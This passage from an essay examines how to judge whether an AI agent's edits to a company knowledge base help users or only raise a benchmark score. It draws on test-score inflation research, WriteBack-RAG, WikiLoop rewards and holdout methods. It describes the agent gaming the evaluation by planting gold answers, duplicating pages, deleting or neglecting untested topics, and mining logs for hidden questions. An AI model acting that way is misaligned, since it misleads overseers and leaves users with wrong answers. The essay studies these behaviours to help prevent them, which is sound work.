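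On average, the estimate is at most 1/n too high, which is half a percentage point here. Random sampling error is larger, typically about five points for a sample like this. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit on the missing share that holds for any pattern of demand, but it is very loose. At 95% confidence, the limit is about nine points above the estimate for 10,000 questions. For 200 questions it is above 100%, which makes it useless.

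The 60% is the share of future questions whose needs don't appear in the sample. The existing pages may still answer many of these questions well, so the system may get a smaller share wrong. But if the company used these 200 questions as its fixed question set, the score would provide no direct evidence about most of what users ask next.

The result depends on how finely the company groups its questions. Suppose it counts topics instead of needs, and that all the tested topics are equally popular, as are all the untested ones. About 28 of the 100 topics would then appear exactly once in 200 random questions, giving an estimate that the random sample misses topics that attract 14% of traffic. The actual test misses topics that attract 40%. Random sampling would cover far more topics with the same number of questions, but with too few questions on each topic to measure accuracy there.

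The formula doesn't work on a hand-picked test. No topic appears exactly once in the company's question set, so the estimate would be zero. The formula also assumes that questions are drawn independently and that demand is stable. Two hundred questions from the day of an outage would violate this, because most would be about the outage. Logs leave out questions that people stopped asking because the system had failed to help, so neglect can make a topic look less important than it is.

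Stenmark's counts suggest that the missing share shrinks slowly as a sample grows. In one week of 2002, the manufacturer's employees typed 25,320 search words, and 18.8% of these were words that appeared only once. In nearly four weeks of 2000, they typed 69,360 words, and the share was 15.0%. These percentages are Good–Turing estimates of the chance that the next word would be new. The estimate was only about four points lower for the larger sample, which had almost three times as many words, although the logs come from different years. Google has an enormous sample, yet 15% of its daily searches are still new to it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022).

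### When common questions should come first

Concentrating on common questions can still be the right choice. One more point of accuracy on an average tested topic raises the company's usefulness 4.5 times as much as a point on an average untested one, so the tested topic should come first if both points take the same effort. Further gains usually get harder as the tested topic improves, and once a point there takes more than 4.5 times as much effort, it is better to work on the untested topic.

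Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, in their model, rewarding only the attributes with the greatest benefit per unit of resources raises total utility as long as the robot wastes nothing and stays close to the starting point. Once the robot moves farther away, the person has to update the reward or stop it.

When demand doesn't guide the work at all, as on Wikipedia, many of the best articles can be ones that few people read. *Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities* (Warncke-Wang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2015) compared the quality ratings of articles in four languages with their page views over four weeks. English Wikipedia had 4,353 rated articles in its top class. If quality had matched demand, these would also have been the 4,353 most viewed. Only 5.0% of them were, and 47.2% had so few views that their popularity matched one of the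 two lowest quality classes.

Across the four languages, 42.7% of views, or 2 billion a month, went to articles at least two quality classes below what their popularity justified. Articles on countries, pop music and psychology were among those that lagged behind demand, while cricket and tropical cyclones had many excellent articles with few readers. Warncke-Wang and colleagues point to earlier surveys in which volunteers said they contributed mainly for fun. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) describes the shortfall as worrying because many of the affected subjects matter to public affairs.

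This mismatch is the opposite of the company's, because here the popular pages were neglected. A test on popular topics would have encouraged editors to improve them. The comparison is rough because page views don't show whether readers found what they needed.

Matching quality to popularity would not be ideal either, because the 2.2 million least viewed English articles would all be stubs, often just a paragraph or two, even though together they have many readers. According to GroupLens' *wasted effort and missed opportunities*, a summary by the research group behind the study, the 4,500 most popular articles averaged over 4,000 views a day each and the bottom two million averaged three. The bottom group therefore got about 6 million views a day in total, roughly a third as many as the top group.

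The case for common questions also depends on all mistakes being equally bad. Suppose 0.1% of the company's users ask how to cancel the scheduled deletion of an account, and a wrong answer does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes. This topic should then get about four times as much weight as an average tested one, although it gets only a twenty-fourth as much traffic. Usefulness, measured as the share of correct answers, doesn't account for this difference in harm either. To include it, the company would have to multiply each question's share of traffic by the harm done by a wrong answer.

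The argument also does not justify a test whose questions someone chose because they are easy to mark. "How long do I have to restore a deleted file?" has a short answer that a judge can check, whereas "Why does my file keep disappearing?" may have a dozen answers. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) criticise tests of language models for covering only what their designers thought to ask, a problem they call availability bias. They instead ask a model to state everything it can about a subject and compare its statements with reference documents. Even so, their usual collection of 20 web pages contained only 41% of the information in a collection of 200.

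If the company had chosen its 25 topics for easy marking and they attracted only 25% of user questions, the same changes in accuracy would do much more harm. The score would still be 80%, but usefulness would fall from 60% to

U = 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 35% = 45%.

A test based on real traffic can also stop matching that traffic over time. Stenmark listed the manufacturer's 100 most common full queries for 2000, 2002 and 2004. Of the 198 queries on at least one list, only 25 were on all three, and 134 were on just one.

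## How to tell an edit that helps users from one that only raises the score

A failed test question can reveal a fact that is missing from a knowledge base or hard to find in it, and fixing the problem may also help people who ask other questions. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *WRITEBACK-RAG*. They used training questions with known answers to add text to a copy of Wikipedia, then measured the effect on questions they hadn't used to write it.

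### Passages written from training questions

WriteBack-RAG processes each training question in four steps:

1. The *utility gate* compares two answers from the language model, one without any documents and one with five retrieved documents. The question goes forward only if the documents improved the answer and made it at least partly correct.
2. The *document gate* has the model answer again with each of the five documents alone. A document stays if the answer with it beats the answer without any. If no document qualifies, the two that ranked highest stay.
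3. In the distilling step, the model picks out up to eight relevant sentences and rewrites them as one short passage. It sees the question and the sentences but not the gold answer.
4. The passage goes into a separate index. Later searches cover both indexes and merge the results into a single list of five.

The separate index leaves the original documents untouched, so an operator can inspect the new passages or discard them all. The passages averaged 72 to 93 tokens, depending on the benchmark, while their source text averaged 183 to 489.

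Lu and colleagues tested four ways of using retrieved documents on six benchmarks with two small language models. All 48 combinations improved, by 0.35 to 5.81 points, with an average of 2.14. Fact-checking gained the most, and questions about single attributes of people and things gained the least. The smallest gain on those attribute questions amounts to 13 of 3,724 questions. The 48 results share test questions and source documents, so they are far from independent. Still, luck is unlikely to explain gains on all six benchmarks.

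The passages also helped when used with a different method from the one that produced them. Lu and colleagues swapped passages between ordinary RAG, which puts all the documents into one prompt, and RePlug, which combines the model's predictions from each document separately. The methods gained 2.38 to 3.82 points with each other's passages and 2.26 to 3.38 with their own.

### Whether the answers leak

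The distilling model never sees a gold answer, so Lu and colleagues argue that the gains don't come from gold answers leaking into the passages. But the gold answers still determine the model's input.

Suppose the hypothetical company has extended its restore period from 60 to 90 days, but the gold answer is still 60. The retriever finds three old pages and two new ones, and the model answers "60 days". This is marked correct, so the question passes the utility gate. The document gate then keeps the three old pages, which lead to that answer, and drops the two new ones. The distilling model receives only outdated evidence and writes a clear, well-sourced passage with the wrong period. Crucible reached its near-perfect scores in a similar way, by using gold facts to choose among sentences it had retrieved.

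This kind of selection probably wasn't the main source of the gains. When Lu and colleagues made the document gate much stricter, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 34.8% to 33.8%. On another, no document passed the gate for 96% of the questions that reached it, so the two top-ranked documents stayed by default, and the scores still rose. The experiments don't include a direct test, which would compare these passages with ones distilled from documents not filtered by gold answer.

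Every fact in the new passages was already in the knowledge base, provided the model added nothing of its own, which Lu and colleagues admit it might. But a passage can raise the score without any new facts, by stating an old one in a form that retrievers rank higher. Lu and colleagues say the training question only serves to locate the right documents, yet in their prompt they also tell the model to "reuse important terms from the question and evidence", which makes the passage easier to find for that question.

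They also argue that a passage tailored to one question would rank too low for other questions to matter, so such passages couldn't explain gains on unseen questions. This is sound as an account of their results, but it doesn't show that the index is free of such passages. If 90 of 100 new passages help only with their own training questions and the other ten help more widely, accuracy on unseen questions still rises. A company that scores its documents on the same questions the agent works from would count all 100 as improvements.

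Lu and colleagues treat the swap between methods as evidence against memorised answers. However, both methods used the same training questions and retriever, and their scores were nearly identical without the new passages. The swap shows that the passages suit two similar answering systems, but not whether they suit a different set of questions.

Even the unseen questions were similar to the training questions, because each benchmark supplied both. *GDPevo* (2026) tested transfer between fields. Skills that agents wrote from five worked business tasks generally helped with other tasks in the same field, but in another field they made results worse in five of six cases, by up to 5 points. Skills based on feedback about the agents' own attempts transferred better. With these skills, practice on customer-management tasks improved finance results by 5.9 points, compared with 2.6 for customer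 management.

WriteBack-RAG raised F, the accuracy on fresh questions like those the agent worked from. Its effect on usefulness in a company is unknown. Carry-over is also unknown, because Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training questions with the new passages in place. The new passages could harm unrelated questions, although Lu and colleagues argue that they cannot because the retriever will ignore irrelevant text. Any new passage in the top five displaces an old one, and an average gain can hide individual losses.

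### Seven kinds of test preparation

Schools face the same problem when officials reward or punish them according to test scores. Some of the resulting gains reflect learning, and some reflect familiarity with the test. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) sorted the ways teachers prepare students into seven kinds, based on how each is likely to affect what a gain means. Each kind has a counterpart in curation.

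| Test preparation | In a school | In a knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Spend more time on instruction | Write an article on a subject that has none |
| Working harder | Cover more in the same time | Check and correct more pages |
| Teaching more effectively | Find a better way to explain something | Merge scattered facts into one clear page |
| Alignment | Match lessons to the official standards | Match pages to a list of subjects the company wants covered |
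| Reallocation | Move effort from untested material to tested material | Improve tested topics and neglect the rest |
| Coaching | Practise incidental features of the test | Copy the wording of test questions or suit the judge's habits |
| Cheating | Give students the answers | Copy gold answers into documents |

The first three usually bring real gains, while any gains from cheating shouldn't be trusted. Whether alignment helps depends on how good the standards are and what it displaces. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, warned that alignment doesn't protect a test from inflated scores.

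Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways, as Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, explained. He treats a test as a weighted mixture of many elements of performance. The conclusion that people want to draw from the test is another mixture, with different weights. Let eᵢ be true performance on element i, wᵢ its weight in the test and vᵢ its weight in what people care about. If the test measures each element correctly, the gain in the score exceeds the gain people care about by

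Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) × Δeᵢ,

where Δeᵢ is the change in performance on element i. In the company's example of neglect, the tested topics have a weight of 1 in the test and 0.6 in usefulness, and the untested topics have weights of 0 and 0.4. Accuracy rose by 15 points on the tested topics and fell by 25 on the others, so the excess is 0.4 × 15 + (−0.4) × (−25) = 16 points. This is the whole coverage gap, and it arises even though every measurement is correct. Reallocation can also be beneficial, if effort moves towards things that matter more.

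Coaching makes test scores a less accurate measure of what students know. Koretz describes a New York mathematics standard on comparing numbers in scientific notation, which state tests covered with five questions over four years. Four of the five listed four numbers in this notation and asked for the largest. A teacher could train students to pick the number with the largest exponent, and to compare the leading figures if there was a tie, without explaining what an exponent is. The students would get those questions right but might fail when asked to use the notation for anything else.

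An investigator has to ask questions in a different form to expose that coaching, and questions on different topics to expose reallocation.

### How audit tests exposed inflated scores

Researchers usually detect score inflation with an *audit test*, a second test that covers much the same material but that teachers feel little pressure to prepare students for. If students have learned more, they should improve on both tests. According to Koretz, the first empirical study of the problem was a randomised experiment published in 1991. Four years after a district changed its tests, third-grade mathematics scores were too high by half a school year. The teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores, though they faced no formal rewards or penalties.

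A clearer case comes from Kentucky, which in the early 1990s began to reward and penalise schools according to a new test made up mostly of written answers and practical tasks. The legislature required the test to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of students, which made NAEP a good check on the state's results. Two years later, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to lift an average student above roughly 77% of the original group. They hadn't risen at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

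*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge or skills.

Scores on two tests can differ for innocent reasons, such as one test fitting the curriculum better or different students taking it. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics pointed to the number of students with disabilities who were left out. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who took the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So the lack of progress in the first two years didn't mean that Kentucky's students never improved.

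Audits across the country have tended to find small gains. Education Week (2011) described a National Academies review that put the average gain on outside tests at about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), a handbook for test specialists, still lists inflation, coaching, reallocation and cheating among the unintended effects of accountability.

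A company can audit its knowledge base by having someone write fresh questions and testing both an old copy and the current one on them. In the example where the score rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy on fresh questions of the same kind rose from 60% to 66%. The first gain is five times the second, a slightly worse ratio than Kentucky's in mathematics. The audit also needs questions from the 75 untested topics, ideally drawn at random from what users ask, to show whether those topics have been neglected.

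A correlation between the score and an outside measure is poor evidence that a gain is real. In Kentucky, the correlation between the state test and the audit stayed stable while state test scores became badly inflated. If every school's score rises by the same amount without any learning, the ranking of schools and the correlation stay the same. Similarly, topics with higher scores may keep getting better user ratings even if none of the recent gain is real.

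Koretz also describes a proposal to place unfamiliar audit questions inside the ordinary test and compare scores on the two kinds of question. An early trial found some score inflation. But the audit questions are few, so their average is imprecise. If the company mixed 20 fresh questions into its set, the average score on them would have a standard error of about 11 points. That is barely precise enough to detect the 24-point gap between 90% and 66%, and far too imprecise to detect a 10-point gap.

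### Checks for a single edit

An audit measures the combined effect of months of editing. The effect of a single edit is usually much smaller than the audit's sampling error, so to judge one edit, the company needs checks aimed at what that edit changed.

It helps to check first whether the documents caused the failure. *Magnolia* (2026), which describes a computational chemistry AI agent with long-term memory, compares three conditions: no memory, full memory, and no memory but with the decisive facts pasted into the prompt. If the agent fails without its memory but succeeds with the pasted facts, it lacked knowledge rather than reasoning ability. This happened in all four tasks tested, and correcting an error in the memory fixed the agent's behaviour without changing the model. Four tasks are a small sample, but the comparison is easy to copy. If the answering system still fails with the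 relevant rule in its prompt, adding another page won't help, and an edit that makes the question pass anyway is suspect.

The easiest way to check the edit itself is to reword the question. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz repeated an older rule that students with real gains can cope with "unfamiliar particulars". For example, a customer might ask, "I trashed a file in March, can I still get it back?" Someone should write several such versions without looking at the edit, then run them on the knowledge base before and after the edit. If only the original wording improves, the agent has fitted the page to that wording. But a page that says just "60 days" may pass every version, because an embedding retriever finds it by meaning and the expected answer is the same each time.

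A neighbouring question about the same page is harder to game. "How long do I have on the free plan?" will expose the missing 30-day limit, and a question about files erased by an administrator will expose the missing exception. These questions have to be based on the company's rules rather than the edited page, because questions based on the page would miss any condition the agent cut.

An edit may be useful even if answers to neighbouring questions don't improve, since the system may already have answered them correctly. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly reports that a memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points, but brought no such benefit where the unseen tasks contained none of the failures it could repair. The company should therefore choose some neighbouring questions that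 failed before the edit, to look for benefit, and some that passed, to look for harm. Neither group will reveal damage to answers that depend on other pages.

Testing edits with a different answering system can reveal text that suits the quirks of one retriever or model. In WikiLoop, edits improved the measure of success by 0.111 with the evaluator used in training and by 0.084 with a separately trained one, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained. A passage that loses all its benefit under a different retriever was probably written for the old one. But this check rarely catches planted answers, because any competent system will find and repeat them.

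Tracing the text to a source catches invented facts and wrong gold answers. For each new sentence, a reviewer looks for support in a source that predates the edit and is independent of the test, such as a contract, a policy or the product's documentation. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for AI agents, includes a weaker version of this check. Its judge sees a list of what the memory contains and is told not to reward an answer that matches the hidden gold answer but contradicts or omits what is stored. This catches an answering system that departs from its documents, but it doesn't help if an agent has already planted the gold answer in them, so the reviewer of a curated knowledge base has to go back to the original sources.

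A citation isn't enough either. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) points out that an interpretation with a citation is still an interpretation. A sentence can also match its source word for word and still be wrong, as in an example passage printed by Lu and colleagues. The passage correctly describes cadmium chloride as slightly soluble in alcohol, but two sentences later states that "it" forms crystals soluble in water or ethanol, which is an alcohol. The model copied that sentence unchanged from a document about another compound, cadmium tetrafluoroborate, so "it" now refers to the wrong substance.

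Source tracing also misses anything the agent left out or deleted, and it accepts accurate text no matter how many times the agent duplicates it. A stricter check is to give the question and the sources to a second agent that has never seen the gold answer, then compare the two edits. If the second agent includes conditions that the first left out, the first probably wrote its edit to raise the score.

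A reviewer can also remove the question from the set and ask whether the edit is still worth keeping. The score can't settle this alone, because most good repairs fix one answer and leave the other 199 unchanged. The company needs another reason to keep the edit, such as a support ticket, a logged search that found nothing, or a rule in the sources that no page mentions. A bare "60 days" has no such reason. This test can wrongly reject edits that address rare but serious problems, which may have left no trace in the logs, so the reviewer should also consider how much harm a wrong answer would do.

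The most direct check is to show the old page to half of real users and the new page to the other half, then compare how many ask again or contact support. If the share of solved problems rises from 60% to 70%, the company needs about 350 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100,000 questions a month, an average untested topic would supply enough for both versions in about six weeks, but an average single test question, asked ten times a month, would take almost six years.

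User outcomes can mislead as well. A customer who reads "60 days" may leave satisfied and discover the 30-day limit only when the file is gone. Another may solve a problem with information they already had. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes a way to handle the second difficulty for agents with a memory. A judge examines what information the agent got from a memory entry, what the agent already knew from earlier messages, what it did next and what happened afterward. The judge must consider competing explanations before crediting the entry. A company could apply this method to a sample of support conversations, though it often won't know what a customer did after reading the answer.

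### The checks applied to eight edits

The table shows the probable results of the checks for eight edits to the company's knowledge base, assuming the agent has made each edit on a copy, where a reviewer can still reject it.

| Edit | What the checks would probably find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact added: how to restore a shared folder | Reworded and neighbouring questions improve, and the product documentation supports the text | Keep |
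| Scattered facts merged: one page on files of former employees | Questions that need several facts improve, but a condition may have been lost or attached to the wrong case | Keep after comparing it with every source |
| A stale page corrected: 60 days becomes 90 | The current policy supports it, but a test with the old gold answer marks it wrong | Keep, and correct the gold answer |
| An FAQ entry for a question that makes up 3% of traffic | It is worth having even without the test question | Keep, with the conditions or a link to them |
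| A bare answer string: "60 days" | The free-plan question fails, and no reason to keep it remains without the test question | Reject |
| A fifth copy of the restore article | Rewordings may improve and the text is accurate, but questions that also need another article get worse | Reject, and add search terms to the original |
| An untested page deleted: database backups | One test question improves, but questions about backups fail | Reject, unless the page is obsolete |
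| A heading reworded to match a test question | The exact wording improves, while other wordings may gain or lose | Keep only if the wordings customers use do as well or better |

The score can rank edits badly. Correcting the page may lower the score by half a point, while adding the fifth copy may raise it by half a point. The copy also passes the source-tracing and rewording checks, and perhaps a change of retriever. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask a question that needs a second article to answer, such as whether a customer can restore a file that a former employee deleted.

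The deleted page leaves a reviewer no new text to read or trace, but the search logs show which questions retrieved the backup page over the past year. If there were many, the company should run those questions on the copy without the page. If there were none, the reviewer can check the product documentation to see whether the procedure still exists, because a page that nobody needed last year may be the only help after a server fails.

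Merged pages need the most careful reading because a merge can help and harm users at once. A former employee's files may follow one deletion rule while the account is suspended and another after it closes. If an agent combines the two rules in one paragraph, sentences that were accurate on their original pages can become misleading. Asking a related question outside the fixed set about each type of account would catch this.

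The reworded heading is the hardest edit to judge. "How long do I have to restore a deleted file?" may be a better heading than "Retention and recovery" because it is closer to the way customers speak. But if most customers write "get back" or "trash", a heading with those words would serve them better than one copied from the test question.

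## Rewards and question sets that are harder to exploit

A company can build some of the checks for single edits into the reward, so that an edit that fails them lowers the agent's reward. WikiLoop, in which Ming and colleagues train an agent to edit a wiki, is a detailed example.

### How WikiLoop scores an edit

The editing agent receives a new source document and the current wiki, and proposes an edit. A second model, the navigator, answers a few questions by searching the wiki, once before the edit and once after it. Up to three are affected questions, which the edit should help answer, usually because they draw on the same pages or sources. Two more are guard questions, which are unrelated to the edit and show whether it has made other answers worse.

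Let ΔA be the average change in performance on the affected questions and ΔG the average change on the guard questions. The reward is

R = ΔA − 0.25 × max(0, −ΔG) − 0.03 × E − P,

where E is the size of the edit and P is a set of penalties for poor structure. An edit that changes nothing earns 0, and one that the software can't apply earns −1.

Performance on a question depends on more than the answer. If C is the answer's correctness and V is the share of the required evidence that the navigator found, both from 0 to 1, performance is

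0.60 × C × (0.2 + 0.8 × V) + 0.35 × V,

minus up to 0.05 for a long search. A correct answer with all the evidence earns 0.95 before that deduction, and a correct answer with none earns 0.12.

| Part of the reward | Effect it addresses | How an agent could still satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on affected questions, with credit for evidence | Planting | Add the expected answer to a page that already leads to the right source |
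| Penalty for losses on guard questions | Duplicates that crowd out other pages, and harmful deletions | Damage only pages that no guard question needs |
| Edit size: characters added, up to 3,000 | Duplication | Plant short answers, or delete text, which costs nothing |
| Structure: unlinked pages, very short pages, extra pages and very long passages | Duplication and crude planting | Put the copy or planted answer inside an existing page |

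Suppose the hypothetical company used this reward, and one of three affected questions asks how long customers have to restore a deleted file. If the navigator has found no evidence, a new page that says only "60 days" raises the average by 0.12/3 = 0.04. But the reward also subtracts 0.05 because no page links to the new one, 0.03 because it has fewer than 200 characters, and about 0.003 for the extra page, so the agent loses about 0.04 overall.

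If the navigator already finds the right article but answers incorrectly, a planted 60-character sentence in that article raises the average by 0.60/3 = 0.20 and incurs a length penalty of 0.0006. A 3,000-character explanation of the full rule would raise the average by the same 0.20 but incur a penalty of 0.03. The reward therefore discourages the crude page but is slightly higher for the planted sentence than for the better explanation.

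WikiLoop's agent has less opportunity to do this because it writes from the source document without seeing the questions or gold answers. A company that shows its agent the failed questions would lose that protection.

### What the guard questions achieved

Ming and colleagues compared four ways of training the editing agent. The first column of results shows the gain in correct answers, and the others use the combined measure of correctness, evidence and search length.

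| Training | Gain on affected questions, in points | Gain with the training navigator | Gain with a separate navigator | Loss per guard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example edits | 4.9 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Reward for performance after the edit | 6.2 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Reward for the change, without guards | 12.8 | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| Full reward | 12.1 | 0.111 | 0.084 | 0.016 |

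Rewarding the change in the result worked much better than rewarding the final result, because a wiki that was already good scores well even after a useless edit. Adding guards cut the losses on unrelated questions by about two-thirds and reduced the gain by only 0.7 points.

The reduction in guard losses from 0.046 to 0.016 was statistically reliable. The rise from 0.077 to 0.084 with the separately trained navigator was not, so the results don't show that guards make edits more useful to other answering systems. The rise in guard losses from 0.025 to 0.046 when the reward switched from the final result to the change was also not statistically reliable. Ming and colleagues trained each version only once, and their tests don't account for variation between training runs.

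The WikiLoop experiment discarded every edit after scoring it, so it can't show what happens when hundreds of edits accumulate. Training and testing also used the same collection, 860 works by five Chinese prose writers, although the test questions were new. WikiLoop beat the earlier LLM-Wiki by 2.5 to 4.4 points on two other question sets without further training, but its navigator had also improved, so better editing may not account for the whole gain.

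### What a few guard questions miss

If an edit breaks 1% of the answers elsewhere in a knowledge base, two randomly chosen guard questions will reveal the damage only 2% of the time. About 300 would reveal it 95% of the time. Two can be enough for training, because the agent makes thousands of trial edits with different guards, so a damaging habit is eventually penalized. But two guard questions offer almost no protection to a company deciding whether to keep one particular edit.

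WikiLoop's guards also come from the same author as the edited material, so they can't detect damage to pages about the other four authors. Guards from one part of a collection protect the long tail only in that part. If a company chose guards from the same department as the edited pages, for example, questions about file storage would not reveal that the agent had deleted the only page on database backups.

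WikiLoop can also miss damage to the edited page itself, because questions that share a page or source with the edit can't be guards. If an agent deletes the 30-day limit for free plans from an article, a question about that limit is excluded from the guards and may not be among the three affected questions either.

The weight of 0.25 is also low. Average performance on the guards has to fall by 0.4 to cancel a gain of 0.1 on the affected questions, even though the guards represent nearly everything else that users ask. But with only two guards, a much larger weight would mostly penalize noise, because the formula counts random losses and ignores random gains.

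Averages also hide some of the damage, because a score can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In WikiLoop's reward, an improvement on one guard question can offset a loss on the other. Ning (2026) measured this effect in *Same Agent, Different Answers* by expanding a web index from one of its seven parts to all seven, with the same 400 questions, retrieval settings and language model. The share of exactly correct answers fell by 1.5 points, but 40 answers changed in meaning and stayed changed when the model answered again. Some of these changes were improvements, and a single edit is a much smaller intervention than this expansion.

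Ning also found that 10.9% of repeated answers disagreed in meaning when nothing had changed. A company that ran each guard question once before and once after an edit might therefore see about one in nine answers change by chance. It should run each question at least twice on each version and look at individual losses.

One way to find good guards with less compute is to rerun only the search step for thousands of logged questions, then generate answers for those whose top five passages changed. This would catch many cases of crowding and deletion, but it would miss cases where an agent removes a condition from a page without changing the page's rank. No guard of this kind detects an outdated page that nobody updates, because the answer is equally outdated before and after edits to other pages.

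### Changing what the agent is tested on

Neglect and planting depend partly on the agent knowing which questions are scored. The company can make those questions harder to identify, and it can choose questions that better represent its users.

| Measure | Effect it addresses | How an agent could still satisfy it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Planting | Predict likely questions and write a bare answer to each | Failures can't guide repairs, so the agent needs other questions to work from |
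| Fresh samples from user logs | Planting and neglect | Copy frequent log questions without adding the conditions | Experts must keep writing gold answers |
| Weights by traffic | Neglect of commonly asked topics | Ignore rare topics, or fail users until they stop asking | Someone must group the logs by topic |
| A reserve of rare topics | Neglect of the long tail | Give each topic a thin page that answers only the obvious question | Few people may know the right answers |
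| Questions that need several articles | Duplication | Write a combined page for each likely pair | They are harder to write and mark |
| Blind evaluation | Planting and wording that suits the judge | Infer the judge's habits from which edits it accepts | The company must run a separate system |

Random sampling from the logs weights questions by traffic automatically. In the earlier example of neglect, the fixed set gave 80%, but a fresh random sample of 200 questions would give about 59%, plus or minus seven points.

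That sample would include only about 80 questions on the 75 rare topics. To watch them more closely, the company could choose 20 of these topics at random each month and ask five questions about each. If accuracy on the rare topics fell from 60% to 35%, 100 answers would be enough to detect the fall, since the estimate would be 35%, give or take nine points. Each topic would have only a 2.4% chance of going untested for a whole year, so the agent couldn't safely ignore any of them. The reserve would still leave out topics too rare to be on the company's list, but the company can use a Good–Turing estimate from the logs to see how much traffic they attract.

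When the company combines the results, it should weight the rare topics at 40%, their share of traffic, regardless of how many questions it asked about them. It should also take the traffic shares from a period before the agent began editing, so that neglecting a topic can't reduce its weight.

As in an audit, the company should run each new sample on both the current and previous versions of the knowledge base, instead of comparing this month's score with last month's.

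### Keeping the evaluation out of reach

Agents sometimes find test answers outside their prompts, so hidden questions are safer in a blind evaluation. The company sends a copy of the knowledge base to a separate system, which holds the questions, gold answers and judge's instructions and returns only a result. Dietz and colleagues, whose Crucible system showed how much a system can gain from knowing such secrets, recommend platforms of this kind. They point to TIRA, which runs blinded experiments for one of the evaluations at TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems.

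Their other proposed safeguards include several different judging prompts and a judge model that developers can't use. These make it harder to tailor output to a single judge, but they don't make the evaluation unpredictable. Dietz and colleagues designed Crucible with this kind of evaluation in mind. Without any secret prompts or gold facts, it outscored the conceptually similar GINGER by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure. The two systems differ in other ways, so knowledge of the evaluation may account for only part of the gap.

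A company also has to keep the test questions out of its ordinary search logs. Otherwise, a curating agent that reads the logs for failed searches would find the whole hidden set there, and planting would be easy again.

### The Ladder

Even a system that returns only a score gives something away each time, because the agent can keep whatever happened to raise it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a way to limit this for data-science competitions, where contestants submit predictions many times and see their scores on hidden data. Applied to a knowledge base, the method has four steps:

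1. Choose a minimum improvement, such as three points, and record the best published score so far.
2. Run the new version on the hidden questions without showing the result to the agent.
3. If the result beats the best score by more than the minimum improvement, publish it, rounded to a multiple of that improvement, and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise publish the old best score again.

If each rise in the published score must exceed three points, the score can rise only about 30 times, and the agent learns nothing from smaller changes. This limits how much the agent can learn about the hidden questions.

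Blum and Hardt proved that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best version submitted so far, where true accuracy means accuracy on the whole population from which the questions came. With n questions, k versions and a minimum improvement η, the probability of an error greater than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) + 1).

For 1,000 versions, a total error of at most ten points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 43,000 questions. A million versions would require only about 67,000, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of versions. With the company's 200 questions and 1,000 versions, it guarantees only that the score is within about 63 points of the truth, which is useless.

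These are worst-case figures, and the method can work well with fewer questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a contestant who submits random guesses, keeps the ones that score above average and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard scored the result far too high, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce. They also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition that had hardly any overfitting to prevent. Its ranking was nearly the same as the ordinary one, so the protection had little downside.

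A second form of the Ladder sets the minimum improvement automatically from how much the answers vary between versions of the knowledge base. For answers marked right or wrong, it publishes a new score only if the square of the net gain exceeds the number of answers whose mark changed. An edit that fixes one answer and breaks none does not pass, because 1 is not greater than 1. An edit that fixes two and breaks none passes, but one that fixes three and breaks one does not, because the net gain is still two and four marks changed.

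This would stop an agent from raising its score one lucky answer at a time, but it would also reject most good repairs, because each fixes only one test answer. The company would have to submit edits in batches, where a harmful edit can go unnoticed among useful ones. The company must also deploy the version that earned the published score, since the Ladder keeps showing that score even when a newer version is much worse.

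The Ladder addresses planting by trial and error. It does not stop an agent from planting gold answers obtained elsewhere or from neglecting every topic outside the hidden set. The set also has to be larger if several agents share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the required number of questions grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, apart from logarithmic factors, so five agents need about five times as many questions as one.

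### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only the best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a method called Thresholdout that can check every version. It uses a working set, which the agent may see, and a hidden set:

1. Choose a threshold, such as four points, and a budget for the number of times the method may reveal a discrepancy.
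2. Score the new version on both sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, report the working score. This costs nothing, because the agent already knows it.
4. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with some random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, stop and collect a new hidden set.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent can't learn much from results just above or below it. With high probability, every reported score is within a chosen margin of the true accuracy until the budget runs out. The method can score a very large number of versions, because the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. Discrepancies require more questions. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes, the number of bad versions the method can handle grows at most with the square of the number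 of hidden questions.

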